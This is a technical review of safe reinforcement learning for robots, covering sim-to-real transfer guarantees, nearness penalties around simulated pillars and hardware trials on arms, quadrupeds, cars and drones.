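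For a policy that keeps the robot away from the hazard, a more direct argument doesn't need $L$. It uses *clearance*, the smallest distance between the robot and the hazard's surface along a path. If the simulated path has a clearance of 2 cm and the real gripper never strays more than 1 cm from that path, the gripper can't touch the pillar. The designer then needs a limit on how far the robot drifts over the whole path, because small errors at each step can add up unless the policy corrects them.

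A policy that sometimes enters the pillar is much less predictable. For example, a policy that cuts through it in 1 of every 20 simulated episodes, spending 2 steps inside each time, has an average undiscounted cost of 0.1 per episode, well under a limit of 1. If the real gripper jams on those occasions and stays in contact for another 58 steps, the average rises to 3. The simulation then understates the cost by a factor of 30, even though its collision frequency is correct.

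### Why randomizing the simulator is not enough

Ordinary domain randomization requires the policy to meet its cost limit on average across the simulators. As with averages over episodes, low costs in most simulators can offset a high cost in one, and the real robot may behave like that simulator.

Apart from the problem with averaging, randomization can fail even when every simulator is close to reality. As and colleagues construct an example in which a robot chooses between two actions. Each action leads either to a region where the robot earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a region with neither reward nor cost. In all the simulators, the first action leads to the costly region with probability 0.51 and the second with probability 0.50. In reality, each probability is 0.01 higher. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cost limit of 4.59, the first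 action just meets the limit in simulation. It also earns more than the second, so training selects it, but its real cost is 4.68. The second action would have stayed within the limit. As and colleagues show that this can happen however small the simulation error is, because a policy whose simulated cost is already at the limit will exceed it if the real cost is any higher.

Widening the range of simulators may not help either. In one study, As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with throttle settings between 0.4 and 0.6, then tried wider ranges, the widest being 0.1 to 0.9. In every case the car exceeded its cost limit when they tested it in a more realistic simulator. The training simulator left out the forces between tyre and ground, and varying the throttle setting could not add them. A simulator with a penetrable pillar likewise leaves out contact forces.

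Chen and Hu (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that domain randomization can succeed under mild conditions without any real training data. They bound the gap between the policy's return on the real robot and the return of the best policy for that robot. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that this bound grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of candidate simulators, and proposes using existing real data to concentrate on the plausible ones. But even a tight bound on return doesn't guarantee safety, because if a collision lowers the return by 5, a gap of 5 could mean either a slower route or a collision.

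### Adding disagreement to the cost

SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", builds the lemma's extra term into training. It replaces the cost of each step with

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\ \max_{\xi} D_{\xi}(s,a)$$

where $\xi$ stands for one simulator's physical properties, such as its friction or motor strength, and the maximum picks out the simulator that is most wrong about that step. Theorem 4.2 states that a policy that solves the training problem with this larger cost, and so keeps its average simulated cost within the limit $d$, also has a real cost of at most $d$. This follows directly from the lemma, since the larger cost already includes at least as much mismatch as the lemma adds.

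The theorem requires the future cost to have a finite Lipschitz constant and the mismatch to be finite everywhere. A policy that meets the stricter limit must also exist, and training has to find it. If the simulator is too inaccurate, there may be no such policy.

The larger obstacle is that nobody can compute this cost from simulation alone, because both $L$ and the mismatch depend on the real robot. SPiDR substitutes the disagreement among simulators, in the following steps:

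1. Draw a batch of simulators with different physical properties, and for each one draw a further group of $n$.
2. Run the policy in each simulator of the batch. At every step, give the same state and action to the $n$ simulators in its group and record the next state that each predicts.
3. Compute the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as position or speed, and add the variances together to get $v(s,a)$.
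4. Record the step's cost as $c(s,a) + \lambda v(s,a)$, where $\lambda$ sets how cautious the policy should be, and continue the run from the state in the original simulator.
5. Train on the recorded runs with any method that keeps a cost below a limit.

For example, if four simulators put a car at 0.97, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03 m along a track, the variance is 0.0005. With $\lambda = 200$, the step's cost rises by 0.1. A policy can lower this cost by driving in ways the simulators predict consistently, often by driving more slowly. In three simulated tasks, As and colleagues found that groups of 8 or more simulators were enough to keep the cost within its limit.

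A second theorem uses $v$ to bound the real mismatch. With high probability, the largest mismatch at a given state and action is at most the sum of a constant times $v$, terms that shrink as $n$ grows, and a term that reflects how far the real robot lies from the randomized simulators as a group. Adding more simulators doesn't reduce that last term. The theorem also assumes that the simulators' predictions always differ by some minimum amount. Without this assumption, the variance could become far smaller than the mismatch it is meant to bound, because variance is a squared distance.

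For a penetrable pillar, the term that doesn't shrink is the important one, though this too is an inference and not a claim in *SPiDR*. Every randomized simulator lets the gripper through the pillar, so their predictions inside it can agree closely while all of them are wrong. SPiDR then adds little to the cost of entering, because the disagreement is small. The hazard's own cost still discourages entry, but nothing in the method indicates that the simulators are least reliable there. If the pillars were solid and their stiffness varied across simulators, the predictions would at least differ at the moment of contact.

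The simulator does not determine $\lambda$ either. To set it, As and colleagues first choose a range that makes the added term about as large as the ordinary cost. They start at the top of that range on the real robot and lower $\lambda$ until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the starting value is high enough, and choosing that value requires some knowledge of how good the simulator is. In trials on a race car and a four-legged robot, their method met cost limits that ordinary randomization broke, but the theorem alone does not specify which $\lambda$ to use.

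Other work tries to measure the mismatch. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between the simulator and the real system for each state and action, with a stated level of confidence. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) has the robot identify its physical properties from real data. The paper proves that the real cost exceeds the training limit by at most a Lipschitz constant times the identification error. This constant raises the same difficulty near a solid edge as $L$ does in the lemma.

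### Guarantees from sample environments

*SPiDR* addresses robots that move differently from the simulated robot. Hsu and colleagues address the danger that a robot will meet rooms it has never seen. Their method has three stages. In "Sim", the robot practises in a wide variety of randomized rooms. In "Lab", it practises in rooms like those where it will work. In "Real", it is deployed in new rooms, which they assume come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms.

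Their guarantee uses *PAC-Bayes* theory, which bounds how well something learned from a sample will do on new cases. It applies to a probability distribution over policies, from which the robot draws one for each run. Let $P_0$ be the distribution after the Sim stage and $P$ the one after fine-tuning in $N$ Lab rooms. With confidence $1-\delta$, the expected score in new rooms satisfies

$$R_{\text{new}}(P) \ge R_{\text{lab}}(P) - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

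The score $R$ runs from 0 to 1 and can be the share of runs without a collision. The *KL divergence* measures how far fine-tuning has moved the distribution from where it started. Even if the distribution hasn't moved, a guarantee with 99% confidence requires subtracting about 0.20 from the Lab score with 100 rooms and about 0.07 with 1,000. Hsu and colleagues say a reasonably tight guarantee needs at least a few hundred rooms, so they simulated the Lab stage as well.

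Using 1,000 rooms based on realistic floor plans, Hsu and colleagues obtained a guaranteed safety rate of 0.708. The measured rate in new simulated rooms was 0.794. They then ran a real four-legged robot three times in each of ten indoor locations, and it avoided collisions in 26 of the 30 runs, or 87%. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a true rate between about 69% and 96%. It is therefore consistent with the guarantee, but 30 runs are too few to confirm it. The ten locations were also chosen to resemble the simulated rooms, so the trial provides little evidence about what happens when the two differ.

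A backup policy, not a reward penalty, made these robots safe. It was trained to stay as far from obstacles as possible, and it took over whenever the robot's predicted closest approach was too small. In the Lab stage, adding a collision penalty to the reward did not significantly reduce violations. A version with neither the penalty nor the backup policy had a guaranteed safety rate of only 0.304 in the realistic rooms. Success in new simulated rooms also depended on the margin at which the backup policy took over, with rates of 68% at a margin of 0.05, 79% at 0.10 and 76% at 0.15. In one case with the largest margin, the backup policy steered the robot away from its target and into trouble near a wall.

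The simulator treated the robot as a circle with a 25 cm radius when checking for collisions, and a collision ended the episode, so the robot never practised passing through furniture to reach its goal. But the guarantee assumes that the Lab rooms represent real motion and camera images. Unlike the lemma in *SPiDR*, it has no term for errors in the simulator.

Tangri and Calliess object that the guarantee in *SPiDR* applies to the training procedure, not to the particular policy about to be deployed. Their method, Dejavu, tests each new policy on real data before deployment. The data are recorded runs of an older policy that already works safely on the real system. Dejavu estimates the new policy's real cost by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would be more likely to choose. It deploys the new policy only if a cautious upper estimate of that cost is within the limit.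 A bad simulator increases the amount of data the test needs but does not weaken the guarantee.

Tangri and Calliess compared methods on three tasks, using a second simulator in place of the real world and allowing at most a 10% chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy. Both Dejavu and SPiDR stayed within the limits, but SPiDR earned less reward and needed $\lambda$ tuned for each task. Dejavu was allowed 10 million steps of "real" data in each of the two larger tasks, which would take about 139 hours on a robot that takes 20 steps per second. Dejavu also needs an older policy that is already safe among the real hazards, and a robot that has just been trained with penetrable obstacles usually has none.

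## Simulation experiments with obstacles the robot can pass through

If only contact is penalized, the best path tends to skim the pillar's surface. Hao measured how far from the pillars policies learn to stay under such a penalty, and what happens when the pillars are thicker than in training.

### Pillars that thicken after training

The robot is a simulated Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints. The centres of the two pillars are about 12 cm apart, and the pillars start every episode in the same places. At each step both drift at random by up to 5 mm, but never more than 15 mm from where they started. The policy can learn from the penalties roughly where the pillars stand, but it cannot detect the drift or a change in radius.

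Hao trained the policies with a pillar radius of 30 mm, then tested them, with no further training, at six radii from 30 to 55 mm. Over that range the gap between the pillars narrows from 64 mm to 14 mm. It would close at a radius of about 62 mm. For each of the main versions of the reward, Hao trained 30 policies from different random seeds and tested each on 50 targets. Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update.

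One version of the reward penalizes only contact, at the usual 0.2 per step. Another adds a penalty for coming near a pillar.

### Why raw success is misleading

Hao's main measure, *safe success*, leaves out the episodes in which the gripper reaches the target through a pillar:

$$P(\text{safe success}) = P(\text{reach}) - P(\text{reach and collide})$$

At the largest radius, the contact-only policies reached the target in about 99% of episodes but collided in 90%, and their safe success rate was 9.5%. The policies with the nearness penalty reached the target slightly less often, so they would look worse if judged by arrivals alone.

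The gap between the two measures also matters with solid objects. *SafeDojo* (2026) reports both for robots that follow written instructions among obstacles, and interprets a large gap as a sign that the robot can finish its task but still touches the obstacle. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) also reports safe success, but counts any disturbance of the hazard as a collision. Of the episodes flagged by this rule, 82% included actual contact between robot and hazard when there was no safety filter, and 48% did with the filter. Two studies can therefore report the same safe success for different amounts of contact.

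### Skimming the surface

The contact-only policies did stay close to the surface, with an average minimum clearance of 9.6 mm at the training radius. They may have kept some distance because the pillars drift, so a path that grazes a pillar's usual position will sometimes cut through the pillar.

Even 9.6 mm may overstate the true clearance. Hao measures it only once per step, and the gripper can move 5 cm in one step. If two successive positions are 5 cm apart and each lies 9.6 mm outside a 30 mm pillar, a straight line between them can pass within 1 mm of the surface.

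With pillars of 30 mm radius, safe success was 92.5%. It fell to 69.3% at 35 mm, 32.9% at 40 mm and 9.5% at 55 mm. The first 5 mm of extra radius should leave about half the clearance averaged over all targets, but safe success still dropped at 35 mm because the paths to some targets pass closer to the pillars than average.

### A penalty for being near

Hao's alternative begins to penalize the gripper 80 mm from the pillar's surface. It borrows the idea of an *artificial potential field*, in which obstacles repel the robot more strongly as it approaches. At each step the program computes

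$$\Phi = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{safe}}-\max(d_i,0)}{d_{\text{safe}}}\right)^2$$

and subtracts $1.5\,\Phi$ from the reward. Here $d_i$ is the horizontal distance from the gripper to the surface of pillar $i$, which is negative inside the pillar, and $d_{\text{safe}}$ is 80 mm. A pillar contributes to the sum only while the gripper is closer than $d_{\text{safe}}$ and no higher than the pillar's top. For a single pillar, the penalty is 1.5 per step at the surface, 0.375 at 40 mm and zero from 80 mm outwards.

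Moving slightly further out reduces the penalty a lot near the obstacle's surface but hardly at all near 80 mm, where it still lengthens the path. The learned paths fell between these distances, with an average minimum clearance of 47.9 mm, where the penalty is about 0.24 per step. The safe success rate stayed at 94.3% up to a radius of 45 mm and was 89.4% at 55 mm.

The full reward also included a penalty for rising above the pillars, so Hao trained 30 more policies with this height penalty but without the nearness penalty. Their average clearance was 8.4 mm, and their safe success at 55 mm was 7.5%. The margin therefore comes from the nearness penalty. The gripper never rose above the pillar tops in any version, even with the contact-only reward, which had no height penalty. Most of the paths Hao scripted over the top earned less reward than the learned paths around the side.

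Policies also stopped colliding much sooner with the nearness penalty. Hao looked for the first checkpoint after which a policy never collided in the tests run during training. The median was 15,000 steps, the earliest checkpoint, with the nearness penalty and 127,500 steps without it. Nine of the 30 contact-only runs were still colliding when training ended at 150,000 steps.

### A stored distance

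Since the policies have no information about the pillars, each follows the same path to a given target whatever the radius. At their closest, the policies with the nearness penalty pass 77.9 mm from a pillar's centre on average, and the contact-only policies pass 39.6 mm from it. Each extra millimetre of radius reduces the clearance by a millimetre. At a radius of 55 mm, the nearness policies have 22.9 mm of clearance left on average, while the contact-only paths run about 15 mm inside the pillar.

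So the nearness penalty produces a path that leaves extra space around the pillars, and the robot would follow that path even if the pillars were gone. It doesn't learn to perceive a pillar or judge its size. Hao therefore limits the result to a fixed workcell in which only the pillar size and the small drift are uncertain.

Varying the radius during training could also produce a margin. A contact-only policy would then probably keep further from the centre, because some paths that clear a thin pillar would touch a thick one and incur the penalty. Hao deliberately kept the radius fixed to test the policy on sizes it had never met, so the study can't show whether the nearness penalty works better than randomizing the radius.

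### Larger penalties, visible pillars and other algorithms

The nearness penalty also applies inside a pillar, where it raises the total penalty from 0.2 to 1.7 per step, so the gripper may have kept its distance only because contact was penalized more heavily. Hao tested this by training contact-only policies with penalties of 5 and 10 per step, with 10 runs each. A penalty of 5 left the clearance almost unchanged, at 9.9 mm. A penalty of 10 raised it to 17.3 mm on average, but only 2 of the 10 policies had a safe success of at least 50% at the largest radius, compared with all 30 nearness policies.

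The penalty of 10 reduced collisions at the training radius from 6.5% to 1.0%. Hao doesn't rule out that a still larger penalty would produce a reliable margin.

The contact-only policies might also have failed because their inputs didn't include the pillars. Hao therefore trained 20 more policies of each kind that received the gripper's position relative to each pillar and its clearance. The contact-only policies still collided in 13.5% of episodes at the training radius and 83.1% at 55 mm. The nearness policies collided in at most 1.2% of episodes. Hao suggests, but did not test, that with a penalty of 0.2 per step a detour may not increase total reward even when the policy receives the pillar's position, which fits the break-even arithmetic above. Nobody combined these inputs with the larger contact penalties, and a policy trained with both might well adjust to a pillar's size.

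The pattern also held with two other learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, which reuse experience from earlier in training. But with each algorithm, two of the 20 nearness runs mostly failed to reach the target, so the contact-only policies had higher safe success at the training radius. Hao had also retrained two early TD3 nearness runs with more frequent updates because they had not converged.

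The last comparison was with a classical planner with no learning. At every step it reads the pillars' true positions and radius, and combines a pull towards the target with a push away from each pillar. It never collided and reached 90% of the targets at every radius. It reached the same share with the push switched off, so the pillars did not cause it to miss the other 10%.

| Controller | Runs | Clearance at 30 mm radius | Safe success at 30 mm | At 40 mm | At 55 mm |
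|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, contact penalty 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| PPO, contact penalty 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| PPO, contact penalty 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| PPO, nearness penalty added | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| SAC, contact penalty 0.2 | 20 | 7.8 mm | 99.2% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| SAC, nearness penalty added | 20 | 54.0 mm | 85.5% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
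| TD3, contact penalty 0.2 | 20 | 8.3 mm | 100% | 18.3% | 5.1% |
| TD3, nearness penalty added | 20 | 64.3 mm | 88.7% | 88.7% | 85.5% |
| Classical planner that reads the pillars | – | about 49 mm | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The planner's clearance stays near 49 mm however thick the pillars are, because the planner has access to their radius. Its paths range from 1.22 m with thin pillars to 1.46 m with thick ones, much longer than the learned policy's 0.57 m.

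### What the margin costs

The nearness penalty lengthened the average path from 0.48 m to 0.57 m, or about 19%. At the training radius, the nearness policies never collided but ran out of time in 5.7% of episodes. They reached 84% of the targets at the far edge of the target area and 98% of the rest, while the contact-only policies reached 99% of both. Hao did not establish why the nearness penalty made some targets harder to reach.

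The designer can adjust the balance between these drawbacks and clearance, within limits. When Hao halved the weight of the nearness penalty, or started it at a distance of 40 mm instead of 80 mm, clearance fell to about 25 mm and the policies collided in about 42% of episodes at the largest radius. Doubling the weight raised clearance to 68 mm and nearly eliminated collisions, but 3 of the 10 policies never learned to reach the target.

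Part of the contrast between the two rewards comes from letting the gripper pass through the pillars. The contact-only policy had failed to learn when collisions ended the episode, but letting episodes continue also meant that contact reduced the reward only a little. Hao accepts that this accounts for some of the contact-only policies' steep decline, and says the collision rates measure safety under this reward rather than physical safety.

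### Avoidance on a new task

Hao's policies would not be useful in a different workcell, because the learned behavior is tied to two fixed locations. Grbic and Risi tried to train avoidance that would transfer to new layouts and tasks. Their robot drives across a flat floor in Safety Gym, and its simulated range sensors measure how close the penalized circles are in each of 16 directions.

They divide control between two networks. The policy network proposes an action $a_P$. A separate "instinct" network receives the same observations and the proposed action, and outputs an action of its own, $a_I$, together with a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The robot then executes a blend of the two:

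$$a = m\,a_P + (1-m)\,a_I$$

When $m$ is 1 the policy network has full control, and when $m$ is 0 the instinct network has it.

To train the instinct, Grbic and Risi first trained a policy to reach goals on an empty floor. They froze that policy, added the grid of 24 circles, and let it drive into them while the instinct network learned to intervene. The instinct's reward was

$$r = (1 - hH)\,m\,r_t\,D$$

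where $r_t$ is the reward for progress towards the goal, $h$ is 1 inside a circle and 0 elsewhere, and $H$ and $D$ are constants, set to 100 and 15. On clear floor, the instinct earns most by leaving the policy in control while the robot makes progress. Inside a circle the first factor becomes −99, so the same progress produces a large loss. The formula has an odd side effect, since a robot that moves away from its goal inside a circle earns a positive reward, but in practice the instinct learned to avoid the circles.

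They then paired the trained instinct with a new, untrained policy on two other tasks. In one, the robot had to press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed circles. In the other, it had to cross a grid of 20 circles to reach a box and push it to a goal. For comparison, they trained a policy from scratch without an instinct, and another that had already practised the goal task with hazards.

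On the button task, the robots with an instinct had a median of 608 collisions per training run of roughly 64,000 episodes, or about one collision per hundred episodes. Practice on the goal task also reduced collisions, but by much less. On the box task, the robots with an instinct avoided the circles almost completely, while both comparison policies had large spikes in collisions early in training. The policies' final task rewards were similar, though the instinct made the robot slower and slightly less successful at pressing buttons.

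*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that a network trained on a button task to estimate how close the robot was to an unsafe state helped the robot learn a goal task from less experience. The network was not trained further for the goal task.

Avoidance learned only from penalties can therefore carry over to a new task and layout. This depends on the robot sensing the hazards, and Grbic and Risi assume that hazards look the same to its sensors in every task. Their results also concern collisions that happen while the robot is learning a new policy. The robot could pass through the circles in every experiment, so the instinct was never tested on hazards that physically resist the robot.

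### Changing the hazards

Several recent tests in Safety Gym change the robot but leave the hazards mostly unchanged. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) makes the robot's motors stronger or weaker, while the hazards appear in random places in every episode. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, which follows the protocol of As and colleagues, also changes physical properties and keeps the original definition of an unsafe step. These tests are useful for studying the part of the sim-to-real gap that concerns motion, but they don't show whether a policy would avoid a hazard larger than any in training.

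*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) changes the layout between training and testing, moving obstacles and goals from mostly near the centre of the map to mostly near the edges. It adapts Safety Gym tasks so that the robot cannot sense the obstacles or the goal. The policy receives a record of its earlier episodes on the same map, so it can work out where the obstacles are without changing its network. With the paper's training method, SCARED, safety violations per episode fell as this record grew. Two rival methods that updated their networks during testing failed to reduce violations consistently. A third, which learned by imitating the training histories of other robots, got better at reaching the goal in these tasks but no safer.

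In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) ran the same shift from centre to edge on 100 test tasks. They added a filter that makes an action less likely if its predicted future cost exceeds what remains of the episode's cost limit. The filter raised costs in the first episodes. After that, it reduced the average cost per episode from 4.0 to 2.99 for one simulated robot and from 2.95 to 2.37 for another.

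These robots adapt to a new layout, but they find the obstacles by running into them. That is tolerable when an obstacle only adds 1 to the total penalty. Among real posts, each penalty would be a collision, so this kind of adaptation depends on the robot being able to pass through obstacles, which is also what makes reward-only hazards unrealistic.

*SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) tests a simulated four-legged robot on maps where the number, spacing and size of obstacles differ from those in training. The robot trained on five maps of cylinders with a radius of 0.6 m, and a collision ended the episode. A policy trained with SAC and no safety filter reached 90% success at some point during training. It succeeded in 34% of episodes on a new map with more obstacles, 21% on one with narrower passages, and 17% on one with different radii, a square obstacle and even tighter gaps. With the paper's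 safety filter, which checks whether the robot could still stop before hitting anything, success on the same three maps was 99%, 89% and 61%.

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) reports a similar failure in groups of robots. Policies trained with three robots and three or six obstacles often became unsafe when the number of robots increased. The exception was the paper's own method, which builds the safety constraint into the controller.

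Ending the episode at contact therefore doesn't prevent this kind of failure. The unfiltered robot in *SAFTER* could sense nearby obstacles and could not gain by passing through them, but its success still fell by more than half on the mildest of the new maps.

### What a simulated margin is worth on hardware

A simulated failure is more likely to carry over to hardware than a simulated success. If a policy moves the simulated arm through a 55 mm pillar, a real arm following the same path will hit a real pillar of that size. The contact-only policies' 9.5% success rate is a useful warning, but the nearness policies' 89.4% is much weaker evidence about a real arm, because real success depends on details that the simulation leaves out.

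One of these is the robot's shape. Hao's single-point collision check ignores the links of the arm, which could strike a pillar that the gripper clears. If a real gripper extends 4 cm from the checked point towards the pillar, the 47.9 mm margin at the training radius shrinks to about 8 mm. Any error in following the path or placing the pillar has to fit within those 8 mm. With 55 mm pillars, the average margin is 22.9 mm, so the same gripper would hit them.

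A designer can allow for the gripper's size by adding it to the pillar's radius in simulation, and can measure how accurately the arm follows a path with no pillars nearby. But simulated runs with penetrable pillars can't show what a collision would do, however many there are. When the nearness policies clipped a 55 mm pillar, as they did in 5.3% of episodes, the simulated gripper kept moving. Hao makes no claim about safety in deployment.

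Cinun and Hu also ran some of their policies on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with 30 trials on each of two obstacle courses. The policy without a filter succeeded in 10% of trials on one course and none on the other, while their method succeeded in 73% and 77%. As in simulation, their method did better than the unfiltered policy, but the simulation results were a poor guide to how the methods in between would perform. SEA-Nav, a rival method, succeeded in 94% of episodes on the mildest simulated map and none on the hardest, and in 57% and 13% of trials on the real courses. CBF-RL, another rival, succeeded in 31% of episodes on the hardest simulated map, but in 63% of trials on one real course and none on the other. The real courses also had different layouts from the simulated maps, so these figures can't separate the effect of real hardware from that of a new arrangement of obstacles.

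## Real-robot trials scored by safety violations

Cinun and Hu scored their real robot by whether it finished the course. Other hardware trials measure how often the robot breaks a safety rule. Cameras or joint sensors can detect these violations even when the hazard has no physical obstacle in its place, so a low count on a real robot is not always evidence that it would avoid real obstacles.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

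As and colleagues tested SPiDR, which adds the disagreement among simulators to the safety cost, on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. They trained each policy only in simulation, then ran it five times on the car or ten times on the Go1. For comparison, they did the same with ordinary domain randomization.

The Go1 followed commands to walk forwards or sideways and to turn, with no obstacles to avoid. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint entered the outermost 25% of its range. A joint that can turn 60° in one direction would start to incur the cost at 45°. Large leg movements can make the legs strike each other, which can damage the robot or make it fall. Nothing blocks the joint at 45°, so the real robot can enter the outer range as freely as the simulated one.

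The car had to reach a goal past three obstacles at fixed positions. The project page by As and colleagues calls them "tire obstacles", so physical tyres apparently stood on the track. The cost is calculated from the car's position and speed, which were tracked by motion capture, and not from contact. It equals the car's kinetic energy at each step within a set distance of an obstacle's centre. Each step outside the arena has a cost of 1. The paper does not report what happened when the real car touched a tyre.

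On both robots, ordinary domain randomization met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real robots, while SPiDR stayed within it in both settings. The car's cost covers both driving too close to an obstacle and leaving the arena, so a high total doesn't necessarily mean a collision. The car trained with domain randomization often overshot its goal and earned less reward than the slower SPiDR car. On the Go1, the two methods lost similar amounts of reward in the move from simulation to hardware.

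As and colleagues first ran the Go1 experiment with SAC as the learning algorithm. When they repeated it with PPO, domain randomization again stayed within the limit only in simulation, while SPiDR also stayed within it on the robot.

As and colleagues also ran RAMU, a method that trains in a single simulator and allows for error by estimating future reward and cost cautiously. On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison is weak because RAMU ran with its default settings and without domain randomization. The researchers think the missing randomization is the main reason RAMU failed, and say that combining RAMU with domain randomization might work better.

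A simpler remedy would be to train with a stricter limit and hope that the real cost stays under the original one. As and colleagues tried training limits of 7.5 and 0 on the car. The real cost fell but remained too high, and the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the limit of 0.

SPiDR's result on the car depends on its caution setting $\lambda$. On the real car, As and colleagues tried values of 0, 45, 55, 60 and 65, and with $\lambda = 45$ the car stayed within the limit and still reached the goal. Because they tuned $\lambda$ on the hardware, the trial doesn't show that a designer could have chosen a safe value from simulation alone.

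In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, a policy trained in simulation keeps learning on a real race car. Before each action, the program adds the safety cost so far to a cautious estimate of the future cost if a conservative older policy takes over after that action. If the total reaches the limit, the older policy takes control immediately. The paper proves that this keeps the robot within its limit with high probability, and reports supporting hardware results. But the proof assumes that the older policy is already safe on the real robot, which is what a transfer trial is meant to test.

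### Virtual circles on a real table

Yang and colleagues built a real version of their box-pushing task, in which the fingertip of a Franka arm pushed a box across a flat surface towards a goal. As in the simulated task, the hazards were virtual circles and the pillar was solid. They resized the simulated objects to match the real ones and converted the real objects' positions into the kind of sensor reading the policy had received in training. They then transferred the policy to the arm without fine-tuning.

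They tested ten layouts. Their method pushed the box to the goal within 60 steps in eight of them and never entered a hazard. In the other two, it ran out of time or got stuck around the obstacles. A policy trained with a Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during training, also committed no violations on the same ten layouts but never got the box to the goal.

The successful method avoids hazards by planning around them, not by learning from a penalty. Its high-level learned policy, whose reward includes no safety term, only chooses a nearby point for the fingertip to move toward. A *trajectory optimizer*, a program that searches for a good path under stated constraints, then plans a route of 30 waypoints to that point. The optimizer increases the weight on obstacle distance until the route clears every hazard by a set margin. A second learned policy then follows the route.

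The trial therefore shows that a planner can keep a real arm out of virtual hazards. The Lagrangian policy, which learned from a penalty, also had no safety violations, but it couldn't push the box to its goal and so may seldom have had reason to go near a hazard. When Yang and colleagues replaced the planner in simulation with a policy that had learned avoidance through a Lagrangian penalty, the average number of unsafe steps per episode rose from 0 to about 40, 24 and 7 on three pushing tasks.

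A virtual hazard is still a reasonable test of a real robot's sensing and motion up to the moment of contact. Yang and colleagues list several reasons their robot might enter a hazard despite the planner, including errors in locating the robot or the obstacle, errors in following the route, and unsafe positions between two safe waypoints. Each of these would take the fingertip into a circle whether or not there was a solid object there.

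### A quadrotor among virtual cylinders

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, come closer to testing caution learned from a penalty. Their simulated quadrotor drone flies to a target among four vertical cylinders, each 0.7 m in radius, and can fly straight through them. The safety penalty rises as the drone nears a cylinder and levels off inside, so that a few deep intrusions don't dominate training. A Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty's weight. The policy receives each cylinder's position and radius.

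In 10,240 simulated test flights, the drone always reached its target and entered a cylinder in 0.44% of flights. The penalty weight had settled at 2.29 during training. When the weight was instead fixed at 4 throughout training, the drone entered a cylinder in 99% of flights. At a fixed weight of 32, it rarely entered one but reached only 19% of its targets.

Tan and colleagues next ran 100 flights in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with the real drone's flight-control software. The average deepest intrusion rose from 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97 mm. They then flew 10 of those cases on a real quadrotor, with no further training, and it never entered a cylinder. On a harder course with gaps as narrow as 1.01 m, it flew a continuous circuit of 12 legs and reached every target, but intruded by up to 8 cm on one leg.

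The drone entered a virtual cylinder. Tan and colleagues could not reproduce the exact shapes of the cylinders in the policy's input, so the physical objects in the flight area were only stand-ins. They also measured clearance from the drone's centre of mass. By the time that point was 8 cm inside a solid cylinder, the rotors would already have struck it.

The same problem affects flights with no recorded intrusion. In about 5% of the simulated flights, the closest approach was less than 1.8 cm. A drone whose rotors reach 15 cm from its centre would have hit a solid cylinder in all of those flights. Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input, which requires no retraining. That could restore the missing margin, but they reported no flight that tested it.

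### Checking each movement in a digital copy

*Digital Twin-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Obstacle Avoidance in Robot Manipulators* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2024) tests an xArm5, a five-joint arm that has to reach a cube without hitting a real box. A *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the robot and its workspace, updates the positions and sizes of the objects from camera images. The virtual arm attempts each task one or two seconds before the real arm. If the virtual arm reaches the cube without a collision, the program sends its joint movements to the real arm. Otherwise, the policy resumes training in the twin until it succeeds.

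Sun and colleagues first trained the policy with a small box in varied positions. The reward fell whenever the arm came within a set distance of the box. They used the simulator's collision detector only to check whether a movement was safe to send, so it did not affect the reward. When they replaced the small box with a larger one, the arm hit it, and their photographs show the collision in both the twin and the real workspace. Retraining took about 100,000 steps, compared with 970,000 for the original training. After retraining, the arm cleared the larger box in both settings.

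Sun and colleagues' policy hit the box even though it received the box's height and width as inputs. It had trained with only one small box. Hao's main policies, by contrast, couldn't detect the change in size when the pillars were thickened. Information about an obstacle's size may be of little use to a policy that has never had to respond to a different size.

Sun and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and give no trial counts. The real arm's safety depends on the check in the twin as well as on what the policy learned. If the camera misses an object or misjudges its height, the check can approve a movement that ends in a collision. Retraining helps only if the change shows up in the policy's inputs.

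### Trials with more runs

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) has the most trials, 500 with a wheeled Clearpath Jackal. Training limited the average cost of the worst outcomes, not just the overall average. The laboratory matched the simulated layout and contained real obstacles, and the robot counted as in danger when it came within 0.5 m of one. Its success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in reality, but its safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%.

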